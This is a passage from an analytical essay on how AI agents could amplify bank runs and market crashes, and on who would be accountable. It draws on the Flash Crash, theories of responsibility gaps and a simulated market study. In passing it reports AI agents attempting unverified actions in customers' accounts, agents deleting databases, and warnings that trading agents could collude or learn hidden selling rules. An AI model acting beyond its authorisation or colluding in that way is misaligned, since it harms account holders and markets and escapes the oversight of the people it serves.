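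The two triggers Barr mentions could work together. In the example with 100 depositors, suppose ten agents move money only because another bank pays more interest. Everyone else is better off waiting. But other agents may treat the outflow as a sign of instability. If eight of them leave for that reason, the total reaches 18 and the rest are better off running too, although nothing has happened to the bank's assets.

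Barr also reported that major banks, which he did not name, had already found AI agents trying to take actions in retail customers' accounts. The banks could not verify whether the agents were authentic, whether the customers had consented, or whether the actions matched the customers' instructions. The headline of Charles's article says that AI can get into accounts "without permission", which goes further than Barr did. He described attempts, and said the banks could not tell whether anyone had given permission. Some of these agents may have belonged to thieves, while others may have been doing what customers had asked.

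Two industry leaders told a banking conference in June that banks' fraud and identity controls were not built for software acting as the customer, according to *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026). During a run, a bank that could not verify agents would have to either let them take money out or block them and risk turning away genuine customers. Reports that a bank is refusing withdrawals are a classic reason for panic.

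Barr called for strict authentication, explicit consent for specific actions, technical limits on what agents can do, and constraints based on both rules and values. Authentication and consent would help against impostors and against agents that exceed their authority. They would do much less to stop a bank run, because an agent can have its owner's full, verified consent to keep her savings safe, and she would want it to move them out of a troubled bank. Only limits on how much money an agent may move, or how quickly, would slow the run.

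Barr said in the speech that traders who rely on a small group of models trained on overlapping data could respond to news in similar ways, as EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports. He added that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading, which fits the British survey figures. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England warned in a June speech that AI "could amplify volatility" when markets are under strain, according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. About 87% of industry respondents in the Fed's latest *Financial Stability Report* named AI as a main risk, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026), though they could have meant many things besides agents.

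### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Automated traders have already amplified a shock by reacting to each other. Computer-driven selling under a strategy called portfolio insurance contributed to the crash of October 1987, but the best-documented case is the Flash Crash of 2010. The two main US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed it in a joint report that September.

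Investors were already nervous that day because of the Greek debt crisis. The E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. By 2:30 p.m., the value of waiting orders to buy it had fallen to $2.65 billion, from nearly $6 billion in the morning. At 2:32, a large investment firm began selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against falling share prices. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

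High-frequency traders, who use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding large positions, were among the first buyers. By 2:41 they had bought about 3,300 more contracts than they had sold. They then began to sell, as they normally do when their holdings build up, competing with the firm's program for the same few buyers. They also traded rapidly with each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, while their combined holdings rose by only about 200.

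The selling program could not distinguish this churning from real demand. As volume rose, it sold faster, which gave the high-frequency traders more contracts to trade among themselves. It finished the order in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours. The E-mini fell by more than 5% between 2:41 and 2:45, and waiting buy orders shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

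At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Buyers came back and the price began to rise, even though the program was still selling. Meanwhile, the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many automated traders had stopped trading when price moves exceeded their own limits, and some orders were filled at the placeholder bids that market makers post without expecting to trade at them. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny a share or less. By about 3:00 most shares had returned to normal prices, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. The E-mini was back near its starting level by 3:08, 36 minutes after the sale began.

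In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied records of every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before. They found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices collapsed. Their programs followed the same rules as on a quiet day, but market conditions had changed, which supports the view that a cascade can happen without a malfunction. The cause of the crash is more complicated than the regulators' report suggests, though. Navinder Sarao, a trader based near London, later pleaded guilty in the United States to manipulating the E-mini with orders he meant to cancel, and prosecutors said that his activity that day had contributed to the crash.

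The quick recovery makes the case harder to interpret. Kirilenko and colleagues call the crash a systemic event, whereas Danielsson's Hong Kong slides list flash crashes among problems that are important but not systemic. For about 20 minutes the market failed in its basic function of setting sensible prices. But the companies behind the shares were worth as much as before, and anyone with cash could profit by buying, so the fall attracted buyers, who ended it. Nothing similar automatically stops a bank run. If the bank in the example has already sold its assets for 70, it cannot buy them back after the panic, and its loss of 40 is permanent.

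## The case that no one would be answerable

When a run costs a sound bank 40, as in the earlier example, people such as its shareholders or the depositors at the back of the queue lose money. On the third view, if AI agents caused the run, there might be nobody who had to explain what happened, correct it and compensate those people. The view builds on arguments about large organisations and complicated machines that predate AI agents.

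### Many hands

A government decision usually involves many officials who each contribute a little, so it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for the result. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought both responses distort what responsibility means. He preferred to ask whether each official helped to cause the outcome, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them.

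In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) rejected some excuses common in organisations, including "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". If that excuses one person, it excuses everyone else who could have done the same thing, and then nobody is responsible. Ignorance is often a poor excuse too. An executive can be responsible for a mistake she didn't foresee if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely.

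Thompson therefore thinks investigators can find many more responsible people than they usually do, but that the harm can be greater than all the individual faults put together. His examples include the financial crisis that began in 2007, to which mortgage lenders, investment banks, rating agencies and regulators contributed. The official US inquiry split along party lines, and the minority objected that "when everything is important, nothing is" because the majority had named so many culprits.

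### Machines that nobody fully controls

Thompson's officials could have understood their own decisions, but Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that this may be impossible with learning machines. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose otherwise. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from the manual what to expect. By switching the machine on, she accepts responsibility for what it does, unless it departs from the manual, in which case the manufacturer is responsible.

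A machine that learns while it operates doesn't fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The operator gave no faulty command. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be responsible. When an accident is nobody's fault, society bears the cost, for instance through taxes or insurance.

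The argument only partly fits today's agents. Many run on models that do not change between updates, so a developer can test the same model its customers will use, though not with every combination of news, instructions and other agents it will encounter. Matthias also assumes that society can't do without learning machines. That may be true of planetary exploration, but companies managed their cash without AI agents until very recently, and a company that could have kept a human treasurer has a weaker excuse. Even Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a risky lift without a proper warning.

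### Blame for the nearest human

When responsibility for an accident is unclear, people may blame whoever was closest to it, even if that person had little control over the technology involved. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In this case, blaming the person protects the technology's reputation.

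Her first case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained from the reactor. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, and the operators relied on readings that wrongly suggested it was too high. They shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters where the accident began.

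Blame doesn't always fall this way. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault. A bank run is public from the first hour, so people are more likely to assign blame before anyone has investigated.

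Agents could put many more people in this position, because firms often require a human to approve what an agent does. Suppose a company treasurer needs 10 minutes to understand a transfer well enough to answer for it. She can properly check 48 in an eight-hour day, but if agents send her 400, she has 72 seconds for each. In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) describe this as a state in which nobody has both the authority to approve a decision and the capacity to understand it. They argue that adding automated checks can make things worse, because a busy reviewer looks at the check results instead of the transfer. The log records the same approval whether or not she understood the transfer, so after a disaster it would show that she approved all 400.

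Romanchuk and Bondar derive this from assumptions about workload, not measurements. They mainly have software reviews in mind, though they say it also applies to payments. The problem also depends on how a firm divides up the work. They suggest making someone responsible for a whole batch of decisions, or for the system that produces them, rather than for each decision.

*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026), a feature first published in *AI Matters*, the newsletter of the Association for Computing Machinery's AI group, argues that the problem is no longer hypothetical. Agents already delete databases, advise patients and draft legal documents, and nobody can simply undo their errors. The feature describes legal and regulatory systems as unprepared for this, but it also proposes ways to close the gap. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) is more pessimistic about agents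 that become important to a whole system, for example by directing financial transactions. It compares them to banks that are too big to fail and warns that the search for a responsible owner may be futile.

### The treasury agent

Suppose 4,000 firms each keep £5 million at the same bank, £20 billion in all. Each firm has a treasury agent, which hands cash management to an agent run by an outside vendor. Forty vendors serve 100 firms each, and all the vendors' agents run on one developer's foundation model. To move money, a vendor's agent deals with the bank's agent.

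One morning the bank announces that it is letting an unused credit line expire. The model misclassifies the announcement as news that other lenders have cut the bank off, and all 4,000 chains withdraw their deposits. The bank can pay out £10 billion without trouble. To pay the rest, it has to sell assets quickly at a loss of £1.2 billion. It fails because the loss is larger than its capital.

| | Could it have foreseen the harm? | Could it have stopped it? | Could it pay £1.2 billion? |
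|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | It knew that an agent can misread news, but not how many other firms relied on the same model | It could have kept back only its own £5 million | No, though it might afford an equal share of £300,000 |
| Vendor | It knew about its own 100 clients | It could have held back £500 million, which would not have saved the bank | Probably not, and even £30 million for its clients' shares might ruin it |
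| Model developer | It knew that many vendors used the model, though perhaps not for what | Yes, if it had found the flaw beforehand | Possibly |
| Bank | It knew that runs happen, and it could watch this one build up | Perhaps, by delaying payments, but that might have spread the panic | No, because the loss has wiped out its capital |

The developer comes closest to meeting all three conditions but still falls short. A foundation model has thousands of uses, and this flaw appears only when an agent with a particular kind of instruction receives a particular kind of notice. The bank could see the total better than anyone else, but only once the run was under way, and every request its agent received was valid.

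The chain of agents makes the firm's position worse. According to *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), an agent that delegates tasks has nominal authority but little information about how the agents below it reason, while those agents have practical control but lack the wider context. Here the firm's agent might have information that moving the money will delay Friday's wages, while the vendor's agent, which decides when to move it, might not.

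### Two kinds of gap

The example can produce two accountability gaps. In a tracing gap, nobody can establish who did what. Each of the four companies has only part of the record, and the firm might see only that £5 million left its account. In a fault gap, investigators know what every party did and find that each acted reasonably, even though the combined result was ruinous.

Better records can close the tracing gap. If every company logged its agent's instructions, authority and model version, investigators could follow each of the 4,000 withdrawals from the bank's notice to the payment.

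But suppose the records show that the model misreads one such notice in 500, while human treasurers misread one in 100. The developer had tested the model thoroughly, the vendors had chosen the most accurate one on sale, and the firms had set sensible limits. If the 4,000 firms had kept human treasurers, about 40 of them would have misread any given notice and needlessly withdrawn £200 million. With the shared model the average is only £40 million, but it consists of nothing at all 499 times out of 500 and £20 billion once. Each firm made itself safer by switching. Complete records would prove this, and so would strengthen everyone's defence. (They would also make a second run harder to excuse, since by then everyone would know about the flaw.)

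Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, reach a similar result by logic. They count a party as responsible for an outcome if, at some point, it could have guaranteed a different one by itself. They prove that, even when everyone can see all earlier moves, a procedure avoids responsibility gaps only if every possible course of events includes a point at which one party could have decided the outcome either way. No firm or vendor in the example ever had that power over the run. A central bank that could always lend in time could have prevented the run, so it would count as responsible under this definition even though it did nothing to cause it.

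Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, go further and argue that above a certain level of autonomy, no one can divide responsibility properly. In a proper division, only those who helped cause the outcome bear responsibility, the shares add up to 100%, and no one's share exceeds the probability with which they could have predicted the outcome. Their theorem applies to loops in which the actions of humans and agents feed back on one another, as withdrawals do in a run.

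Let *a* be the autonomy of the least autonomous agent in the loop, roughly the fraction of its behaviour that is both outside human approval and based on information its supervisors lack. Tibebu and Shemtaga show that nobody in the loop can predict certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − *a*. If the loop has *n* members, their shares add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*), which is less than 1 whenever

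*a* > 1 − 1/*n*.

In a loop of one human treasurer and three AI agents, there is some responsibility that no member can bear once autonomy exceeds 75%. At 80% autonomy, each of the four, including the treasurer, can bear at most 20% of the responsibility, which leaves 20% unassigned. More auditing doesn't help if autonomy stays the same. Chains without feedback don't have this problem.

The weak point is the rule that a person's responsibility for an outcome can't exceed how predictable it was. If a driver races through a village knowing there is a 1% chance she will kill someone, and she does, she is at most 1% responsible under the rule. Most people would hold her fully responsible, because she should not have taken the risk. The missing 20% in the example is therefore partly a product of the rule. Thompson's test, whether someone should have known that this kind of mistake was likely,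 has no such cap.

### Responsibility through deployment

Several philosophers deny that a machine's unpredictability frees everyone from responsibility. The simplest reply is that whoever chooses to deploy an agent accepts responsibility for its acts, much as a dog's owner answers for a bite she did not expect. Matthias's account of ordinary machines includes this idea, but he thinks it fails once the operator loses control. Kiener (2022) asks whether people can close a responsibility gap at will by taking responsibility for what an AI system has done. Goetze, in *Mind the Gap*, proposes "moral entanglement", a form of vicarious responsibility that a person can have for harm without being personally at fault.

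The reply works well for a single agent. The woman whose shopping agent bought a service plan chose to give it her card details, so she has to deal with the retailer, and she can then complain to whoever sold her the agent. The reply also works for a chain of delegation. Naumov and Tao describe a dean who passes an unpopular decision to a committee. The dean remains responsible whatever the committee decides, because she could have made the decision herself. In the same way, a firm that delegates cash management remains responsible for moving its £5 million.

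In the fault gap, however, it is acceptable for a firm's agent to move £5 million out of a bank. If all 4,000 firms accept responsibility for their agents, each admits only to a harmless act. Nobody has accepted responsibility for the bank run, and no single firm had the power to decide whether it took place.

A defender of the reply could say that each firm helped cause the run. Lawyers sometimes ask whether an act was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the harm. Any 2,001 of the withdrawals would have exceeded the £10 billion the bank could pay, and each of those 2,001 was needed to exceed it. By this test every firm is a cause, even though the bank would still have failed if any one of them had left its money in. Causing the run does not by itself put a firm at fault, but a firm would be at fault if it should have known that thousands of others relied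 on the same model, and public warnings from central banks make that ignorance harder to excuse. Even so, each firm's fault is small compared with the failure of a bank.

Accepting responsibility could also mean agreeing in advance to pay, whether or not one is at fault. The firms would then owe £300,000 each, and the bank's losses would be covered without anyone having to prove negligence. Whether the law imposes anything like this is a separate matter. Payment alone might satisfy Königs, who doubts in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022) that such gaps are a serious problem. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. After a bank run, an agreement to pay would compensate the victims but would not by itself give anyone the job of fixing the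 model.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that harm from a machine is either blameless or indirectly the fault of someone such as a designer, manufacturer or regulator, and that what matters is whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. That is a good question about the treasury agents, but nobody in the example was in a position to answer it. Each firm reasonably accepted a 1-in-500 chance that its own agent would misread a notice, but nobody decided to accept the same chance that all the agents would do so together.

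Thompson would give that decision to an independent and knowledgeable body before anything goes wrong. The body would monitor how a system is organised and change it or recommend changes. For the treasury agents, its job would include finding out how many firms depended on each model. If it learned that 4,000 of them could empty one bank on the same morning and did nothing, it would be at fault for the run even though it never moved any money.

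## The case that existing frictions would contain a failure

The treasury example assumes that 4,000 agents can each send £5 million out of a bank in one morning without anything slowing them down. Sceptics think this is unrealistic for now because of frictions, meaning anything that makes an action slower, harder or less tempting, from a password check to a customer's dislike of forms. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, gives technical hurdles and depositor inertia as the reasons why Meta's Muse or another agent won't move all consumers' deposits out of their banks any time soon. This claim covers only households and the near future, so it doesn't rule out a run by companies' agents, or a later one by everybody's.

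### Getting into the account

To move a customer's savings, an agent has to log in to her bank, pass the bank's checks on new payees and have somewhere to send the money. If she has no second account, the agent must open one, and the new bank has to verify her identity. Many banks also send a code to the customer's phone, so an agent without access to the phone has to wait for her to provide the code.

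Banks put up some of these hurdles on purpose. US banks are limiting AI agents, according to International Business Times' *Banks are closing the door to AI agents* (2026). But they may have to reverse this policy, because a bank that shuts agents out could lose the customers who want to use them. The same article describes growing competition for deposits from crypto firms and from stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. British banks have less freedom to refuse, because the law already requires them to let authorised payment firms start a transfer if the customer consents.

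The technical hurdles will probably shrink as agents gain access and trust. They are already smaller for large companies, whose treasury software often connects directly to their banks.

### Inertia

Many people leave their savings where they are even when they could earn more elsewhere. The chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, compared the average US deposit rate of 0.1% with the 3–5% available elsewhere, as the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *"AI代理时代"的银行危机* (2026). At those rates, savings of $20,000 earn $20 a year instead of $600 to $1,000. A household that has ignored such a gap for years will probably also be slow to react to a rumour about its bank.

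However, people leave their money where it is because moving it is a nuisance, and an agent removes that nuisance. Mukherjee (2026), in *AI agents are coming for your bank's easy money*, argues that lenders can no longer profit easily from this inertia. Apollo's economist warns that if every household used an agent, banks could lose much of the cheap money they lend out.

This bank run, as he calls it, would be slower and less dangerous than the one at Silicon Valley Bank, because a bank can keep customers who want more interest by paying it. Paying 3% instead of 0.1% on $5 billion of deposits would raise a bank's costs by $145 million a year, which would hurt its profits but not drain its deposits in a morning. The greater danger is that an agent installed to find better rates would still have access to the account on the day of a scare.

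Inertia also protects a bank only if nearly all its depositors stay put. In the earlier example of a bank with 100 depositors, suppose 70 never move their money and the other 30 have agents that withdraw theirs. The bank sells three-sevenths of its assets to pay the 30. The remaining assets will eventually bring in about 63, but the bank still owes 70. It fails, and the 70 depositors who did nothing bear the loss.

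### Insurance and transfer limits

Deposit insurance is more durable because it is a legal guarantee. The US limit of $250,000 applies to each depositor at each bank, and the UK limit is £120,000. If insurance keeps 82 of the 100 depositors in place, no run can start, because each of the other 18 can face at most 17 withdrawals by others and does better by waiting. Agents could extend this protection, for example by spreading $600,000 across three banks so that insurance covers all of it.

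Insurance covers much less of a company's money. Each firm in the treasury example has £5 million in the bank, and the insured £120,000 is 2.4% of that. Even for households, insurance works partly because of inertia. An insured depositor has no reason to run, and she mainly doesn't move her money anyway because it's a bother. An agent told to keep her money available at all times might move insured savings to avoid waiting a few days for the insurer to pay. As agents spread, insurance could therefore do less to calm depositors, even though the legal guarantee will be as strong as before.

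Transfer limits slow a run without removing its cause. Suppose a bank has a million customers with £10,000 each, and 300,000 of their agents try to withdraw everything. Without a limit, £3 billion could leave in minutes. If each customer can move only £2,000 a day, £600 million leaves on the first day. A bank with £1 billion of spare cash would then last until the second day, which gives it time to borrow.

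But an agent that needs five days to get out has a reason to start earlier, on weaker evidence. US money market funds had a similar problem. They could restrict withdrawals when their liquid assets fell below a set level, and in March 2020 investors hurried out of funds approaching that level. The Securities and Exchange Commission removed the rule in 2023.

Payment limits also tend to rise. Faster Payments, the British system that moves money between banks in seconds, raised its maximum payment from £100,000 in 2010 to £1 million in 2022, although many banks set lower limits for their customers. Companies need high limits to pay wages and suppliers, so this protection is also weakest for the largest sums.

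### Runs on sound banks

A further argument is that runs seldom destroy healthy banks. In *Bank runs historically not a 'death sentence' for banks*, Sanneh (2026) describes a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study of more than 3,000 historical runs. Weak finances predicted whether a run would end in failure or a wider crisis better than panic alone did. If that still holds, faster agents would mostly hasten the failure of banks already in trouble.

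This is good evidence against treating the sound bank in Diamond and Dybvig's model as typical. But the runs in the study happened at human speed. A sound bank could survive by borrowing from other banks, finding new investors or suspending payments until people calmed down. Most of these remedies take hours or days, which a bank would not have in the kind of run Barr fears. Whether the historical pattern lasts therefore depends on whether central banks and other lenders can act as fast as the agents.

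### Jonathan Hall in 2025 and 2026

Jonathan Hall is a former trader and an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee. In *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech about AI systems that choose and carry out trades, Hall (2024) said that the risks lay in future use. Trading firms were cautious because an unpredictable program can lose them money. As Hall understood it, they used deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, to look for trading signals, but traded on those signals with simpler, more predictable algorithms.

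Hall was still fairly relaxed when he appeared before Parliament on 15 October 2025 (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). He said that the Financial Policy Committee saw no systemic risk from the AI that firms had already adopted, and he called the dangers "hypothetical future worlds". He said firms could adopt AI quickly for back-office work but were more careful and tested more where the stakes were high. Tom Mutton, a director at the Bank, added that firms rated roughly 70% of their AI uses as low-impact.

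By November 2026 Hall's emphasis had changed. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports his warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten liquidity, the willingness of traders to keep buying and selling. The warning concerns what agents could do rather than what they are already doing, so it doesn't contradict what he told Parliament. The fear that they would amplify shocks was also central to his 2024 speech.

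The main changes were in the technology and firms' plans for it. In a letter of 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) said that firms were not yet using agents in a way that posed systemic risk. But more of them intended to deploy advanced AI, and Breeden expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly". In November the Bank of England reported that agents had become more sophisticated since July, and that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them.

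According to the same report, energy markets, government bonds and AI shares had all been turbulent since July. Some of the turbulence was amplified within markets, but it had spread little between them, and the UK financial system had held up. This gives the sceptics some evidence that the system's buffers work, although agents did not cause those shocks.

### Old risks of algorithmic trading

Computers have traded for decades, and regulators already know about herding, feedback loops and flash crashes, so AI may add little risk. David Geale of the FCA told the Treasury Committee that in many cases the risk already exists and AI "perhaps exacerbates it". The Flash Crash supports this view, since the selling program followed a very simple rule and prices soon recovered.

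Hall's favourite comparison is Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel prize winners among its founders that nearly collapsed in 1998 after Russia defaulted on its debt. Hall told the committee that the fund's model of fair prices was still right, but that its bets were far too large. He fears that very good AI traders could repeat this. As more money follows one successful strategy, the profit on each trade shrinks, and traders borrow more to keep up their returns.

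Suppose a strategy earns 2% on the assets a fund holds. If those assets are worth five times the fund's own money, the fund earns 10% on its own money (ignoring interest), and a 20% fall in prices would wipe it out. If competition cuts the strategy's profit to 0.5%, the fund needs assets worth 20 times its own money to earn the same 10%, and a 5% fall would then wipe it out.

In the 2024 speech, however, Hall also gave reasons to think AI traders would differ from older algorithms. Researchers had found that a change too small for people to see could make an image-recognition system mistake a panda for a gibbon. A tiny price movement might likewise flip a trading system from "buy" to "strong sell", and a supervisor would struggle to tell whether this was an error or a real insight. A system rewarded for profit could also learn to sell an already cheap asset when it predicts more selling.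 Human traders do this too, but nobody would have written the rule into the AI system, and perhaps nobody would know it was there.

Hall also thinks markets are resilient partly because each human trader can take in only some of the information, so traders disagree. AI systems that can read all of it may converge on the same view. He presents this as an intuition and accepts that AI traders could turn out to be as varied as people.

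The objection is strongest for exchanges, which can pause trading and cancel extreme trades. It is weaker for bank deposits and company purchasing, where software has mostly carried out fixed instructions and people have made the decisions. Agents would bring the known risks of algorithmic trading to those areas without the safeguards that exchanges have built.

### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a general case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread slowly, as electricity did. Inventing a method, turning it into a product and reorganising work around it are separate steps, and the last usually takes longest. It is especially slow in high-stakes work, where mistakes can do serious harm and regulators want evidence, so institutions have time to adapt. One of their examples of adaptation is the new trading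 curbs, including circuit breakers, that followed the Flash Crash. This example is awkward for the sceptics because the curbs came only after the failure.

Adoption in 2026 fits the argument fairly well so far, since only 2% of firms in the British survey had agents with broad autonomy. But AI use among British businesses of all kinds doubled in a year, and Breeden's letter suggests that financial firms' caution may not last.

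Trading may be an exception to slow adoption, because high stakes don't delay adoption much when results are visible within days and rivals can take the business. Early in his career, Hall raced other traders to react to economic data releases. He says computers became so much faster that no sensible person now expects to make money that way. Investors moved their capital to whoever performed best, and slower traders had to leave the market. Hall told the Treasury Committee that high-frequency and quantitative market making would probably be among the first areas to adopt cutting-edge AI.

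Elsewhere, some of the caution comes from personal accountability. Geale said that firms were careful because British rules make a named senior manager answer for each area of the business, including the technology it uses. That caution should last as long as regulators enforce the rules. But the rules mainly deter managers from using agents that could harm their own firms. They do little to prevent the danger in the treasury example, which came from many firms making the same sensible choice. Hall made a similar point to the committee about outages, saying that firms often choose what is best for themselves rather than for the system.

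Human approval is likely to weaken sooner. Sarah Breeden said in June 2026 that relying on a person to approve every agent action was unlikely to be realistic, according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. As agents do more, a firm must hire more reviewers, accept hastier reviews, as with the treasurer who has 72 seconds for each transfer, or let some actions through unchecked.

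Slow adoption helps only if institutions use the time, and their record is mixed. By April 2026, according to Breeden's letter, the Bank was working with other countries to simulate when trading agents might herd, and was adding AI scenarios to its tests of how firms cope with cyber-attacks and outages. In November 2024, British regulators published final rules for overseeing technology suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. The rules apply only to suppliers that the Treasury designates, and 17 months later it had designated none.

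## Shared models or shared rules: which causes the losses

The British rules for critical technology suppliers are based on the assumption that it is dangerous for many firms to depend on a few of them. Nagaraj and Lee reach a similar conclusion about AI agents, because their floor on losses falls only if firms prevent the harmful action or expose fewer agents to the common shock. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) tested one possible remedy, spreading agents over more model providers, in a simulated stock market. It did almost nothing to reduce market-wide losses. Most of those losses came from automatic risk rules, which made agents with different opinions sell at the same time.

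### Kohli's simulated market

The agents in the simulation manage savings for private clients and can hold cash and shares in 20 large US companies. Each trading day, an agent forms a view of each company's shares. Part of the view is common to all AI models, part is specific to the provider of the agent's model, and part reflects the client's circumstances. The agent also tends to expect recent price trends to continue. It acts on new views only when the client talks to it. The chance of that rises with the size of the market's move, from 10% after a day with no movement to 40% after a move of two standard deviations.

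The risk rules run every day, whether or not the client has been in touch. Half of the agents have a volatility target. Suppose a client has £60,000 of her £100,000 in shares and a target of 12% a year. If the estimated volatility of her portfolio rises to 24%, the agent sells half of her shares, however highly it rates them. In addition, 30% of agents have a drawdown rule, under which they halve the client's shareholdings when her portfolio falls more than 15% below its peak and buy back when the loss shrinks to half that.

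The agents' combined sales then lower prices according to a square-root rule:

price fall = daily volatility × √(unabsorbed sales ÷ one day's trading volume).

Quadrupling the sales of a share only doubles the fall in its price. If a share normally moves by 2% a day, selling a quarter of a day's volume lowers its price by 1%, and selling a full day's volume lowers it by 2%. Other investors absorb 5% of the outstanding sales each day. The fall also raises measured volatility, which triggers more volatility targets and makes each further sale move the price more.

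To make the market realistic, Kohli shuffled 8,312 days of actual returns on the 20 shares, from 1990 to 2022, in blocks averaging 20 days. The blocks preserve features such as runs of turbulent days and the tendency of shares to fall together in a crisis. In the main runs, agents manage 5% of the market. The main result, which I call the tail loss, is the five-day fall in the index, caused by agents alone, that only the worst 1% of five-day periods exceed.

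### The effective number of decision-makers

Kohli also calculates how many independent opinions the agents have between them. This number depends partly on how concentrated the providers are, which is usually measured by the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, H, the sum of the squares of their market shares. H also equals the chance that two randomly chosen clients use the same provider. It is 1 with a single provider and 0.1 with ten of equal size.

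One provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, according to figures Kohli takes from the web analytics firm StatCounter. Those figures give an H of 0.66. Businesses that buy access to models spread their money more widely. The three largest providers received 40%, 27% and 21% of that spending, so H is about 0.28 if many small firms share the rest.

Two other quantities matter. The first, h, is the fraction of the variation in agents' views that comes from clients' personal circumstances. The other, ρ, is the fraction of the remaining variation that all providers' models have in common. If two clients use the same provider, their agents' views have a correlation of 1 − h. If they use different providers, it is (1 − h)ρ. Averaging over all pairs of clients gives

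average correlation = (1 − h)(ρ + (1 − ρ)H).

With very many clients, the effective number of independent decision-makers is 1 divided by this average:

effective number = 1/[(1 − h)(ρ + (1 − ρ)H)].

An effective number of 2 means that the average view of millions of agents varies as much as that of two people who think independently. The table uses Kohli's values of h = 0.4 and ρ = 0.48.

| Providers | H | Effective number |
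|---|---|---|
| A single provider | 1 | 1.7 |
| Consumer chatbots | 0.66 | 2.0 |
| Business spending on models | 0.28 | 2.7 |
| Ten equal providers | 0.10 | 3.1 |
| A very large number of small providers | near 0 | 3.5 |

Adding providers can't raise the effective number above 3.5, because models from different providers still produce some of the same views. Personal advice makes more difference. Raising h from 0.4 to 0.8 would bring the effective number at today's consumer concentration to about 6. But h is an assumed value, and when Kohli varies it from 0.2 to 0.9 in other runs, the effective number ranges from 1.5 to 12, so the headline figure of 2.0 is much less certain than it looks.

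### What reduced the losses

The effective number describes opinions, which had little to do with market-wide losses in the simulation. Kohli tested each change below against an otherwise identical market, with the same clients, views and underlying returns.

| Change | Effect on the tail loss |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | +0.2% |
| More personal advice (h = 0.8) | +6% |
| Spreading each sale over five days | −24% |
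| Giving agents different risk-rule settings | −52% |
| Capping agents' trading when it becomes heavy | −35% |
| Slower sales, varied settings and the cap together | −63% |

The margin of error on the first result is about 5 percentage points either way, so a large benefit from more providers is unlikely in this model. Combining slower sales, varied settings and a cap had no measurable cost to clients. The cap, a kind of circuit breaker, applied on about 15% of days by itself but on fewer than 1% with the other two measures in place.

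This is because opinions mostly lead agents to move money between shares. An agent that prefers one company to another sells the second and buys the first, which leaves the index roughly where it was. A rule that halves a client's exposure makes the agent sell half of each of her shareholdings, which pushes the whole index down. Kohli also tested traditional automated advisers that had the same views but reviewed clients monthly, on different days. The tail loss was 1.47 to 1.90 times higher with AI agents, which checked the rules daily and traded at once.

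The best remedy depended on the rule. When every agent had a volatility target, varying the settings cut the tail loss by 65%, while slowing sales cut it by 19%. When every agent had a drawdown rule, slowing sales cut it by 34% and varying the settings had no clear effect. Clients with different mixes of shares and cash already reach a 15% loss at different times.

Kohli also replayed real crashes with agents added. If agents had managed 10% of the market in 2020, these shares would have fallen by about 48% instead of 40%. In 2008 the low point would have been slightly higher, because the agents sold early and started buying back before the bottom. In the model, therefore, agents are most dangerous in a fast crash.

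### Portfolio insurance in 1987

Investors had used a shared selling rule on a large scale before the crash of October 1987. Under portfolio insurance, a computer model calculated how much of a fund to keep in shares at each price level, and the manager sold as prices fell. Most insurers sold index futures instead of shares because this was cheaper.

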